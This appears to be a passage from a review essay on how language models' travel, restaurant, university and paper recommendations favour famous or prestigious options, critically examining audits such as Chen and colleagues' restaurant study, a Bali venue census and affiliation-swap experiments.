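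Czech place names may be easy for a model to invent because many real ones combine a local name with a common word such as *skály* (rocks) or *údolí* (valley). A model can follow this pattern and name a valley that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models invented restaurants and overlooked real ones. Such mistakes matter more on a mountain than in a city, and Pompejano and colleagues describe using chatbots to find little-known hiking routes as neither reliable nor safe.

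### When the famous sights are the better answer

This makes a model more likely to be right about where the famous sights are, which gives them an advantage besides their popularity. Many first-time visitors also want to see these places. Mellors calls them "safe, conventional starting points" and recognises that a chatbot might seem to be interfering if it pushed alternatives on people who had asked for the usual sights. But leaving out the alternatives may reinforce the crowding.

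Famous cities also did well in *Collab-REC*, which measured the share of each traveller's practical conditions that recommended cities met. Banerjee and colleagues put 900 queries to six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, again with a catalogue of 200 European cities. When a single model answered in one attempt, Gemini's cities met 52.0% of the conditions and Claude's met 46.5%. Ten cities drawn at random met 50.1%, and a fixed list of the most popular cities, the same for every traveller, met 67.6%.

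Claude gave no valid answer to about 157 of the queries, which may have lowered its score. The fixed list probably succeeded because large cities offer something for nearly every interest. But the measure favours these cities, because one that fails the condition the traveller cares about most, such as being quiet, can still score well on the others. The test therefore supports famous cities only as a default recommendation.

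The age of the models limits all of this evidence. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Drápela expected the Czech results to be out of date by publication. The models in *Collab-REC* are newer than most of the others, though they too have successors. These newer models still concentrated on part of the 200-city catalogue. Across 900 queries, Claude recommended 66% of the cities at least once and Gemini 64.5%.

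The small open model Olmo appears to have done far better, recommending all 200 cities. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that it has a weaker preference for the usual destinations because its developers tuned it differently. But their figures imply that Olmo gave about 54 recommendations per query instead of the ten requested. A model that lists about a quarter of the catalogue each time will soon cover every city, even if it strongly prefers the usual ones.

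Claude left out 68 cities and Gemini left out 71, even though the instructions supplied the catalogue and about a third of the queries called for unpopular cities. Because the models had the list, failure to recall the names can't explain the omissions.

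## Restaurants that are never named: missing knowledge or selection?

A model can leave out a restaurant because it never learned that the place exists, or because it has the name available but picks others. A developer can make up for missing knowledge by giving the model a list of local restaurants, but a model that keeps leaving out the same places on that list needs a different way of choosing. The European cities that Claude and Gemini left out were all in the catalogue they were given, so those omissions look like selection. Restaurants allow a harder test, because a city has thousands of them and most have few reviews, articles or other traces online.

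The usual measure is the *invisibility rate*, the share of real places that a model never recommends, whoever asks. If V is the set of real restaurants in an area and r(v) is the number of times the model recommends restaurant v across all user profiles, then

invisibility rate = |{v ∈ V : r(v) = 0}| / |V|

The share of real restaurants that a model never names is 1 minus catalogue coverage, with those restaurants as the catalogue. A restaurant counts as visible even if the model recommends it only once in hundreds of answers, so a low share doesn't mean the model spreads its recommendations evenly.

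### With and without a list

Chen and colleagues measured this rate in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each request asked for ten restaurants within five kilometres of a neighbourhood's centre. With 320 user profiles per neighbourhood, each model received 97,280 requests.

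When the models had to come up with names, 31.1% of the names matched no real venue, and the models never named 94.2% of the real ones. Chen and colleagues then drew 100 real venues at random from each area and told the models to choose exactly ten. The models stopped inventing names, but on average they still never chose 41.5% of the venues on the list. The researchers conclude that invention is an "epistemic" failure, which better data can fix, while the invisibility of real venues is mostly an "allocative" one, a stable preference about which places deserve attention.

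The 94.2% partly reflects a limit on how many venues a model could name. Ten names for each of 320 profiles make at most 3,200 different names, so in an area with 5,000 venues, at least 36% would go unnamed even if the model never repeated a name. In the researchers' regression, the number of nearby venues had a coefficient of 0.052, several times larger than any other factor's.

The 31.1% depends on a program that compared each name with a database of venues. The program would have counted a real restaurant as invented if the database lacked it or the model called it by a nickname. Each distinct name also counts only once, so a fictitious restaurant that appeared in 300 answers affects the rate no more than one that appeared in a single answer.

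Invented names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer restaurant visits and fewer Yelp reviews, and web search did little to change which neighbourhoods had the most. With the other factors held constant, richer neighbourhoods had slightly more invented names. Income didn't predict invisibility in either format. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent areas may have more small, private places that residents know well but few people write about.

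### Two reference points for 41.5%

Choosing ten venues from 100 always leaves out 90, so the figure needs a baseline. If a model chose ten at random each time, any given venue would have a 90% chance of missing one list and a 0.9³²⁰ chance, or about two in a thousand trillion, of missing all 320. If the model gave everyone the same ten venues, the other 90% would never be named.

| How ten venues are chosen from 100 | Never chosen for any of 320 profiles |
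|---|---|
| At random each time | Practically 0% |
| From six fixed lists with no names in common | 40% |
| By the five models, on average | 41.5% |
| From one fixed list | 90% |

So for 320 kinds of diner, the models named only about as many venues as would fill six separate lists of ten. The audit ran at temperature 0. At ordinary settings, the models would by chance name some of the venues that never appeared in the audit, though perhaps only rarely.

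An earlier version of the audit covered three models and found a rate of 47.5%. The average fell after Chen and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with its successor and added the two newest models. Newer models may choose a wider range of restaurants, but we can't tell from the two averages which model lowered the rate.

Some of the omissions are also reasonable. The researchers drew their candidates from all food venues, including coffee shops and fast-food outlets, but then asked for restaurants, so leaving out a doughnut shop, for example, isn't necessarily a mistake.

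### A name and an address are not much knowledge

The weak point in the argument for selection is that the models were given only names and addresses. If a model's training data includes 2,000 reviews of one restaurant and nothing about another, there is a reason to choose the first, and listing the second one's name doesn't supply the missing reviews. *Filling the Gaps* (2026) describes this imbalance in recommenders generally, but notes that popularity is an imperfect guide to what a model has learned about a given item.

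The factors that predict a recommendation fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues put all their factors on a common scale, so each coefficient shows the effect of one standard deviation:

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of Yelp reviews | 0.330 | 1.39 |
| Typical spend per transaction | 0.122 | 1.13 |
| Number of visits | 0.114 | 1.12 |
| Yelp rating | 0.023 | 1.02 |
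| Customers mostly from one income group | −0.030 | 0.97 |

For a venue with a 58.5% chance of being chosen at least once, one standard deviation more reviews raises the chance to about 66%, while a rating one standard deviation higher raises it to about 59%. The request contained neither reviews nor ratings, so the models could have responded to them only through what they had learned in training or could guess from a name and address. The link with reviews is therefore what we would expect if the models knew less about venues with fewer reviews.

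All these factors together explain very little. The regression's pseudo-R² was 0.048, on a scale where 0 means the factors don't help at all and 1 means they predict every choice. Whether a model ever picks a venue must depend mostly on other things, such as the type of food, an appealing name or the venue's place on the list.

A better test of selection gives the model the relevant facts, as *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* does in an experiment where twelve models each chose among five hotels. The researchers invented the hotels, so no model could remember them, and set their ratings, numbers of reviews, prices and other features at random. Raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 made a recommendation 31.6 percentage points more likely, while raising its number of reviews from 45 to 2,100 added only 8.3 points. Models therefore use a rating when they can see it, so the weak effect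 of ratings on the restaurant lists probably reflects missing knowledge more than indifference to ratings.

### Blind spots in common

The five models often left out the same restaurants. They shared 18.8% of their blind spots, compared with the 2.0% that Chen and colleagues would have expected if the models' omissions were independent. A restaurant missing from one chatbot's answers may therefore be missing from another's too. The researchers attribute the overlap to the models' training text, much of which comes from the same websites.

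That is plausible, but the order of the list could also be responsible. Chen and colleagues drew one sample of 100 venues for each neighbourhood and do not mention shuffling it between requests. As the evidence on position effects showed, models choosing from long lists tend to favour items near the top. If several models rarely chose from the bottom half of the same list, they would omit many of the same restaurants regardless of their training. In the hotel experiment, order had little effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the three models in the earlier restaurant audit, was about 26 percentage points more likely to choose a hotel that was listed first. Shuffling the 100 venues would show how much of the overlap comes from their order.

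### Richer diners and tourists

Which restaurants the models named depended on who was asking. In the three-model version, the restaurants chosen for the richest profiles cost 106% more per transaction than those for the poorest, and had 38.3% fewer visits. The models recommended places to tourists that were farther away, more expensive and less visited than those they recommended to locals, though the customers there had a broader mix of incomes. For profiles of young people, they chose cheaper places with about 40% more visits than those for adults.

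This popularity bias is odd because more visits make a venue more likely to appear on at least one list, yet the models recommended less crowded places to wealthy users and tourists. The models seem to associate wealth with avoiding the busiest restaurants in a neighbourhood.

Much of the income gap remained in the test with a stated budget. However, Chen and colleagues ran that test only on GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of their models, and the newer ones may make fewer assumptions.

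Reducing presumption can also make more restaurants invisible, since some of the variety in these lists exists only because the models treat rich and poor diners differently. At temperature 0, a model that ignored the profiles would treat all users alike, but it would give them all the same ten restaurants and never name the other 90%.

### From chains to independents

Chen and colleagues also estimated what would happen to restaurants if people followed the lists. Their simulation moves a fraction α of all restaurant visits in a neighbourhood from the places people actually go to the places the model recommends:

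change in visits = α × (share of recommendations − share of visits) × total visits

Multiplying the result by a venue's typical spend per transaction gives the change in its revenue. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100,000 restaurant visits a year and α is 10%. A burger chain's branch with 5% of the visits and 1% of the recommendations loses 0.1 × 0.04 × 100,000 = 400 visits, worth $4,000 at $10 each. An independent bistro with 0.5% of the visits and 2% of the recommendations gains 150 visits, worth $4,500 at $30 each.

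With real visits and α at 10%, the three-model version gave these average changes per venue:

| Venue | Change in yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| Seafood restaurants | +$21,476 |
| Bars | +$18,615 |
| Independent restaurants | +$12,101 |
| Cafés | −$3,277 |
| Fast-food outlets | −$13,004 |
| Chick-fil-A | −$36,921 |
| McDonald's | −$41,405 |

The models recommended McDonald's much less often than people visit it, even though it is one of the most famous restaurants in the world. A plausible reason is that people eat there far more than they praise it in writing. This result complicates the claim that language models favour big businesses. The hotel experiment adds weak evidence against that claim, since belonging to a chain made a hotel 1.8 percentage points less likely to win.

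Independents gain on average, but many of them lose. In this simulation, a restaurant that the model never recommends loses exactly 10% of its visits. Money moves to the recommended independents from both chains and other independents.

The simulation assumes, probably wrongly, that people who follow a chatbot would otherwise have eaten wherever everyone else does. People who want a quick burger rarely ask for a recommendation, so those who do ask probably weren't going to McDonald's anyway. The simulation therefore probably overstates the losses for fast food, though the competition it shows between independent restaurants may be realistic. It also covers only a single shift in demand and leaves out any later effect of the extra visits on new reviews and new models.

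### A census of Bali

American neighbourhoods have a lot of text about them, and the main audit ran without web search. Pitenin examined a tourist market with search on, and tried to count every place the assistants could have named. He collected all the cafés, restaurants and bars listed on Google's map service for two areas of Bali, Canggu and Ubud. The service returns at most 20 places per query, so when a query hit that limit, he split the area into smaller parts and searched each one. After he added some places that appeared only in the assistants' answers, he had 4,776 venues.

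He then put 96 requests to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity, repeating each several times over a week. The requests came from eight invented kinds of customer, such as a remote worker who needs good wifi or a parent with a toddler. The 2,208 answers contained 9,791 recommendations but covered only 689 venues. The other 85.6% were never recommended. If the assistants had made the same number of recommendations at random, only about 13% of the venues would have received none.

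A tiny stall may be a poor suggestion for a business lunch, so the rate among established places is more informative. Pitenin found that 72.6% of venues with at least 50 Google ratings were never recommended. PPC Land's *ChatGPT and Gemini miss 85.6% of Bali's 4,776 audited food venues* counts 2,173 such venues. About 27% of them were recommended at least once, compared with about 4% of the rest.

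No single venue dominated the answers, and the main difficulty for a venue was being recommended at all. The most recommended venue, a coffee shop in Ubud, received 1.9% of recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%.

Pitenin separates getting onto a list from coming first on it. A venue's own website multiplied its odds of a recommendation by 1.92, a listed price by 1.54, and one standard deviation more mentions on the web by 1.44. The star rating made no detectable difference at this stage, but it did help to predict which venue the assistant named first. Together with the other two experiments, this suggests that the effect of a rating depends on how far a venue has already got:

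| Experiment | What the model had | More reviews | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Names and addresses | Odds × 1.39 | Odds × 1.02 |
| Pitenin, any recommendation | Web search | Odds × 1.64 | No detectable effect |
| Pitenin, first place | Web search | Odds × 1.30 | Odds × 1.17 |
| *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* | Ratings, reviews and prices | +8.3 points | +31.6 points |

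The rows use different scales, so reviews and ratings can be compared only within each row. Pitenin calls the rating the strongest signal for first place, but his figures show a larger effect for the number of reviews.

The Bali results also suggest that models invent fewer restaurants than unmatched names imply. At first, 19.7% of the names in the answers matched nothing in the census, but a web check showed that 38.4% of these mentions referred to listed venues under a nickname, an old name or another spelling. Only one name looked invented, and it accounted for 0.08% of all mentions. Permanently closed venues were a more obvious problem. Models recommended them 93 times, because their reviews and articles stay online.

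Pitenin concludes that assistants with web search rarely invent places and more often recommend ones that have closed. The first claim is less certain than it sounds, because 1,511 mentions (12.1% of the total) still matched nothing after the checks. If even a tenth of those were inventions, they would outnumber the closed venues. PPC Land also points out that the paper's text and one of its figures give different counts of unmatched names. Still, many of the 31.1% of names counted as invented in the American audit may have been real places that the matching program failed to recognise.

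Norly, which funded and conducted the Bali study, sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels, so the study's advice to collect reviews and keep a good website favors its business. Pitenin discloses this and published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. He points out that finding no effect of ratings contradicts the industry's usual message, but that result poses little threat to a company that helps restaurants gather reviews.

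He designed the study partly to test the hypothesis that a listing on Foursquare, an open database of places, makes a venue more visible. A preliminary analysis supported it, with the odds multiplied by 1.70, but the effect disappeared after he fixed errors in how names were matched to venues. He reported the change, which is a better sign of independence. The remaining associations don't prove that a new website would help, since well-run restaurants tend to have websites and many other advantages too.

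### Missing from the search results, or passed over

The Bali study doesn't show whether an assistant found a restaurant in its search and rejected it, or never found it. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases for 533 brands, mostly of business software and services. The researchers, who work at Unusual, a company with an interest in AI marketing, sorted the brands into five tiers by prominence and ran about 37,000 requests through OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. They checked whether each brand appeared in the search material and whether the model then recommended it.

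| Tier | Example | Turned up in relevant searches | Never turned up at all | Recommended after turning up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce | 77% | 0% | 25–41% |
| Challengers | Trello | 60% | 0% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market | Sentry | 23% | 12% | 34–40% |
| Specialists | Logz.io | 8% | 48% | 25–36% |
| Regional | Pennylane | 3% | 52% | 13–26% |

The second column of figures covers all the runs, and the last gives the range across four model settings. Famous brands nearly always reached the model but often lost to other famous brands. Specialists rarely reached it, but those that did won about as often as the leaders, so their obstacle was missing information rather than the model's choice. Regional brands faced both obstacles, but appeared much more often when the request named their home region.

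Of the specialist brands that appeared at all, 60% did so only when Jack and colleagues replaced the assistants' built-in search with an outside search engine. A better search tool could therefore make some obscure businesses visible without changing how the model chooses. Restaurants may differ from software companies, but the low odds for Balinese cafés without a website suggest that search tools miss some restaurants too.

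Even with these records, missing knowledge and selection can be hard to tell apart. A model writes its own search queries and can search for brands it already knows. Jack and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have ruled out a brand before searching, in which case the brand is missing from the results because the model never looked for it.

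## Prestige in rankings of universities, departments and scholarly work

*Prestige* is how highly others regard an institution. It differs from fame, which requires only that many people have heard of a place, and from quality, which is how good its teaching and research are. The three often coincide, so a model that recommends Harvard could be responding to any of them. A model may leave out a café because little has been written about it, but well-known universities are widely written about, and much of that text consists of opinions about their standing.

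A philosophy department's reputation among academics can differ widely from its university's fame. The education company QS scores departments separately on their reputation among academics and among employers. On the latest list, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous reprints in *QS 2026 “World University Rankings” in Philosophy*, the University of Pittsburgh scores 96.0 with academics and 40.3 with employers, whereas Harvard scores 84.2 and 98.4. One philosopher who commented on the list guessed that the employer score reflects a university's prestige among non-specialists, which is close to fame. A model that named Pittsburgh first would probably have picked up philosophers' opinions, and one that named Harvard first might be relying on fame, but neither answer would show that the model had assessed any philosophy.

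### From a survey to the training text

The Philosophical Gourmet Report, a well-known ranking of philosophy PhD programmes in the English-speaking world, openly measures prestige. Daily Nous' *New Edition of “Gourmet” Philosophy PhD Program Rankings* (2024) describes it as a reputational survey of philosophy faculty, with scores from 0 to 5. The editors rank departments by their average score. According to the report's *Overall Rankings*, they leave out teaching and mentoring because evaluators have no reliable information about these for most departments.

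Kerche and colleagues built their rankings of places from a model's pairwise comparisons. In 2011, Brian Leiter, who founded the Gourmet Report, published a ranking of philosophy departments based on pairwise comparisons by people. Leiter Reports' *Paired Comparisons of Philosophy Departments* gives the results after more than 100,000 comparisons. The table compares these results with the QS list and with the top five in Leiter Reports' *Top 50 Anglophone Philosophy PhD Programs for 2024-25* (2024), which lists the latest Gourmet results.

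| Department | Poll, 2011 | Gourmet Report, 2024–25 | QS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 1st in the US | 1st | 1st |
| Oxford | 1st in the UK | 2nd | 3rd |
| Rutgers | 2nd in the US | 3rd | 2nd |
| Princeton | 3rd in the US (tied) | 4th | 13th |
| Michigan | 5th in the US | 5th | 27th |

The four American departments came in the same order in the poll and in the Gourmet survey 13 years later. Their relative quality may have hardly changed, or reputations may just change slowly, and a survey of opinion can't show which. Leiter called the American order "remarkably plausible" and most of the British one "considerably more wacky", but he judged the British departments against the 2009 Gourmet Report, which is also a survey of opinion. He also warned readers not to take small differences in rank too seriously.

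The QS list caused a dispute because it ranks the University of Wollongong in Australia sixth in the world, ahead of Harvard and Princeton. In the 2011 poll, Wollongong wasn't among the top five in Australasia. Several commenters on Daily Nous called the list silly or ridiculous. One of them, Robin McKenna, added that its clash with philosophers' intuitive sense of prestige isn't one of the main reasons it is silly. That seems right, since nobody in the discussion offered evidence that Wollongong's philosophers do worse work than Princeton's.

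QS relies heavily on opinion too. Its 2023 formula for the arts and humanities gave 60% of the weight to academic reputation, 20% to employer reputation and 20% to citations and other research measures. The 2026 philosophy list seems to depend even more on academics' opinions. Rutgers ranks above Oxford, although it leads on only one of the four published scores, academic reputation. Under the 2023 weights, those four scores would give Oxford 87.7 points and Rutgers 82.3. The remaining measure was worth at most five points, too few for Rutgers to catch up, so QS must have changed the weights.

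A commenter who had taken part in the QS survey recalled that it asked for universities with a good reputation and provided no lists of their staff. People answer such a question from memory, which favors the departments that come to mind most easily. A model asked for an open list has much the same task.

Departments can rank differently when they are judged by job placement. USC Dornsife, at the University of Southern California, reports that its philosophy programme placed more graduates in permanent academic jobs than any other in a survey of 123 programmes, but USC is 28th on the QS list. Saint Louis University reports its high place in a ranking based on jobs in *Philosophy Job Placement Project Ranks SLU’s Graduate Program in the Top 10*, but it isn't in the QS top 50. Job placement isn't a pure measure of quality either, because hiring committees may favour prestigious departments.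 Naomi Scheman, a philosopher who declined to take part in the QS exercise, rejects the assumption that all departments should aim at the same kind of excellence.

Departments publicise their places in rankings. Rutgers advertises on its website that the Gourmet Report places it in the top two in the United States and the top three in the world. UC San Diego published a news story when its programme rose three places to 16th in the country. Training text can therefore contain the same survey result many times, in the ranking itself, in blog posts and news stories about it, and on departments' own pages. All these texts draw on the same set of opinions, but a model that learns which words appear together has no obvious way to discount the copies. A student who asks it for the best departments may get the survey's results without learning that they come from a survey.

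Prestige also carries over from one survey to the next. The Gourmet editors automatically included every programme from the previous top 50 in the United States and top 15 in the United Kingdom, and they print the old results beside the new ones. They plan the next round for fall 2027, according to Leiter Reports' *PGR update, and some advice for prospective students* (2026). By then, some of the philosophers surveyed will have seen chatbots' lists. If those lists influenced their ratings, earlier rankings could affect later ones through chatbots, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

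### What models recommend to students

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how ChatGPT ranks philosophy departments, but there is an early account of how it ranks business schools. For *How ChatGPT Ranks The World's Best MBA Programs*, Watson (2023) asked GPT-4 several times for the best MBA programmes. Harvard always came first, while the order of the schools below it varied between answers. The reasons given for choosing Harvard were its brand, prestige and alumni network. Yet Harvard hadn't led any reputable ranking since 2020, and was fifth in the one compiled by Watson's own publication.

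When Watson asked for evidence, the model answered that Harvard had topped the *Financial Times* ranking in 2021 for the seventh year running. Harvard had boycotted that ranking and wasn't in it. Watson then asked for the best programmes for a student-centred experience. Harvard and Stanford again came first and second, and the model left out Virginia, Michigan and Duke, which Watson considers known for that. The top of the list followed prestige even when the user stated a different criterion. This was one journalist's conversation with a very old model. A current chatbot could look up this year's rankings, though many of the pages it found would also report reputations.

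In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger persona audit on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities into 360 profiles of final-year undergraduates. For each profile, they requested three universities with a master's programme "where I have a good chance of acceptance". They repeated every request ten times and analysed more than 25,000 recommendations.

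Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. These countries have about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the QS world ranking, the share of recommendations they would get if every university were recommended equally often. The gap would probably be smaller if the baseline were actual applications, because many students who go abroad choose these countries.

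The audit measured prestige by QS rank. If R is a university's rank, its reputation score is

reputation = (1200 − R) / 1199

so first place scores 1 and 600th place scores 0.5. The table gives the average scores for profiles with a "high-class" and a "low-class" financial background, with the equivalent QS rank in brackets.

| Model | High-class profiles | Low-class profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.96 (44th) | 0.57 (513th) |
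| Llama | 0.90 (116th) | 0.79 (249th) |
| Gemma | 0.65 (415th) | 0.55 (539th) |

The ranks in brackets are only a rough guide, because a university outside the top 1,200 scores zero. Mistral could also have scored 0.57 with six in ten of its choices ranked around 50th and the rest outside the top 1,200.

Shailya and colleagues call the difference "digital gatekeeping", because a poor student may never hear of a top university that offers scholarships. The request was about the chance of acceptance and contained no grades, so the models may have treated wealth as a sign of academic ability. That would be much harder to defend than assuming that a student who mentions money may want somewhere affordable. The wording may also have had an effect, because few real students would describe their finances as "low-class".

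Gender had less effect on prestige than class did, but the models steered male profiles towards engineering and computer science and female profiles towards social sciences. Some of this difference persisted when every profile stated a strong engineering background.

Llama recommended one of the 46 or so Indian universities on the QS list, so the researchers exaggerate slightly when they describe India as completely invisible to all three models. India still scored zero because the measure multiplies the breadth of a country's coverage by the standing of the universities named, and that one university had a standing of zero. Asking for universities within reach of the student's home didn't raise India's score, but it lowered the reputation of the universities the models recommended, from 0.85 to 0.54 for Llama. The researchers treat this as a loss of quality.

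That last step brings the same circularity into the audit. QS bases its rankings partly on reputation surveys, so a lower QS rank is direct evidence that a university has less prestige but only indirect evidence that it is worse. The audit is good evidence that these small models recommend prestigious universities to some students more than others, but it can't show which students got bad advice.

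In *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) tested whether models associate successful people with elite universities. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet invent 432 employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared at a rate of 72.45%, compared with 8.56% in LinkedIn data for the same companies.

The first figure counts mentions rather than people, so an invented employee with degrees from both Stanford and MIT counts twice, which is how GPT-3.5 reached 116.67%. The baseline is also too low, because junior staff dominate the LinkedIn total, whereas the invented employees were split equally between junior, middle and senior posts. The LinkedIn rates were 6.96% for junior, 16.58% for middle and 22.87% for senior staff, or about 15.5% if the three levels are weighted equally. The models therefore exaggerated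 by a factor of nearly five instead of eight or nine.

A model that writes one typical example at a time is likely to exaggerate somewhat, because a small lead can become a large one, as with the sights in the invented city. This can happen without any judgement that Stanford graduates are better, though a recruiter who used the invented profile as a template might end up making that judgement.

### The same work under another name

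A model's recommendation of MIT may reflect the university's actual quality. To test whether the name itself affects a model's judgment, researchers keep the work the same and change only the name attached to it.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models score applicants from 0 to 10 for scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health grants and policy projects. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first experiment, applicants from MIT averaged 7.76 and otherwise identical applicants from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador averaged 7.46, a gap of 0.297 (95% confidence interval 0.175 to 0.422). Changing the applicant's name from John Smith to Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan made no significant difference, though John Smith scored slightly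 lower than the other two.

MIT and Guayaquil differ in country as well as prestige, so a second experiment added the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), a prestigious university in a poorer country, and Framingham State University, a little-known one in the United States.

| | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|
| United States | MIT: 7.758 | Framingham State: 7.467 |
| Latin America | UNAM: 7.525 | Guayaquil: 7.447 |

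Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache calculated the two effects as

prestige = [(MIT + UNAM) − (Framingham + Guayaquil)] / 2 = 0.185

country = [(MIT + Framingham) − (UNAM + Guayaquil)] / 2 = 0.126

Both effects are statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that prestige dominates country. But subtracting the second line from the first cancels out MIT and Guayaquil and leaves UNAM minus Framingham. That difference is 0.058, with an interval from −0.072 to 0.186, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that prestige matters more than country. It does count against the idea that only country matters, because Framingham would then have done clearly better than UNAM.

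A simpler reading is that MIT gets a bonus. The other three universities are within 0.08 points of one another, while MIT is 0.23 ahead of the nearest. With only one university in each cell, the experiment can't separate a general preference for prestige from a specific preference for MIT.

The third experiment changed where an applicant had published. *Nature* raised the score by 1.937 points compared with *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a small open-access journal, while MIT raised it by only 0.341 compared with Guayaquil. Leyva-Vázquez is the small journal's editor-in-chief, and an earlier version of the study appeared in it. This makes the journal an awkward example of low prestige, and one unusual journal can't represent all obscure ones. A preference for *Nature* is also not clearly a bias, because *Nature* rejects most submissions and publishing there is therefore some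 evidence of good work.

In Howell, Wang and colleagues' *Prestige over merit* (2026), the work itself was in front of the model. The researchers took ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS*, removed the authors' names and attached invented ones with an affiliation at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. GPT-4o-mini then acted as editor and as reviewer. Over 402,500 responses, this is what the less prestigious affiliation changed:

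| Outcome | Effect of a low-prestige affiliation |
|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | 1.0% lower |
| Reviewer's quality score | 0.6% lower |
| Editor's rejection without review | No significant change |
| Reviewer's recommendation to reject | 0.5 percentage points higher |

The drop in the editor's score appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained significant after correction for the large number of tests. The effect on rejections was only just significant (p = 0.045). A leading journal had already accepted the papers, so few were close to rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect affiliation to matter more for borderline work.

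They also discuss when it is legitimate to use prestige. In ordinary life, an affiliation can be evidence about a laboratory's resources or record. But in the experiment, the paper was the same whichever name it carried, so they argue that the name gave the model no information and served only as a marker of status.

A gap between the scores of identical papers doesn't necessarily show prejudice. The researchers knew that the papers were identical, but the model saw one at a time, and a reader can't check everything in a paper. Suppose a reader scores a text at 80 out of 100, believes that papers from elite universities average 75 and others 65, and gives this background belief a weight of 10%. The final scores are then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 79.5 and 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 65 = 78.5. A reader could therefore reach a gap of about 1% without any prejudice, if the belief about averages was true.

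Howell and colleagues have some evidence that the model's beliefs are false. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors, and it gave tenure far more often to those at prestigious universities. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. If the reviewing model has similar beliefs, the defence fails because those beliefs are false. Even if its beliefs were accurate, the model would rate an excellent researcher at an obscure university slightly lower each time because of other people's papers.

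Unlike the papers in that experiment, those in Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues' *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) each had a journal name and citation count. The researchers gave eight models a research question and ten computer science papers, and asked which paper best addressed the question. The models also saw each paper's title and abstract, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it). The researchers then swapped everything except the titles and abstracts between prestigious and obscure papers, and asked again.

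The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1. Jinadu and colleagues count every change as bias, but they ran the models at their default settings, where some answers would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated. Only 40.9% of the changes were towards a paper with more prestigious details.

The totals are better evidence than the individual answers, some of which would change by chance alone. The papers that originally had the most prestigious details were 30% of the candidates and got 52.1% of the recommendations. After the swap, the same papers got 32.5%. Chance alone would not lower this total, so the details must have decided at least 19.6% of the recommendations. The users had asked only which paper best addressed their question, though some users would want prestige to count because citations can be a sign of useful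 work.

In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference had the most influence and the authors' institutions almost none, with weights of 0.353 and 0.031 out of a total of 1. Jinadu and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that institutional prestige drives the bias. The pilot can be reconciled with the *Nature* experiment, in which the gap between MIT and Guayaquil was 0.15 points when both applicants had published in *Nature* and 0.53 when both had published in the obscure journal. An institution's name seems to matter most when the model has little other information. A bare request for the best philosophy departments provides no other information, so prestige could have a larger effect there than in any of these experiments.

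### Need, and judgements without names

Models don't always favor the better-placed party. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Both held the same academic rank, but one came from a country in the Global North and the other from a country in the Global South. The researchers used 2,560 pairs of countries and asked about each pair in both orders.

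| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models mostly favored people from poorer countries. People from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won all or nearly all of their comparisons, while the Southern countries chosen least were rich ones such as Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. When both countries had the same income, the preference for the South was weak or absent. Seniority didn't help much. In a second experiment that offered four people of different ranks, GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate over the tenured professor and the others in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions.

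The two small models favoured the North, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also changed its paper recommendations the most when the details were swapped. However, its answers depended heavily on which person was listed first. For paywalled articles, it chose the Southern person in 71% to 87% of cases when that person came first and in 7% to 14% when they came second.

These results show that models do not always favour whoever has more prestige. They are weaker evidence about rankings, because the choice of who gets an article can depend on need, while a list of the best departments is about merit. The scarcity was also artificial. In a pilot where the professor received one request at a time, all five models approved every request, whichever country it came from.

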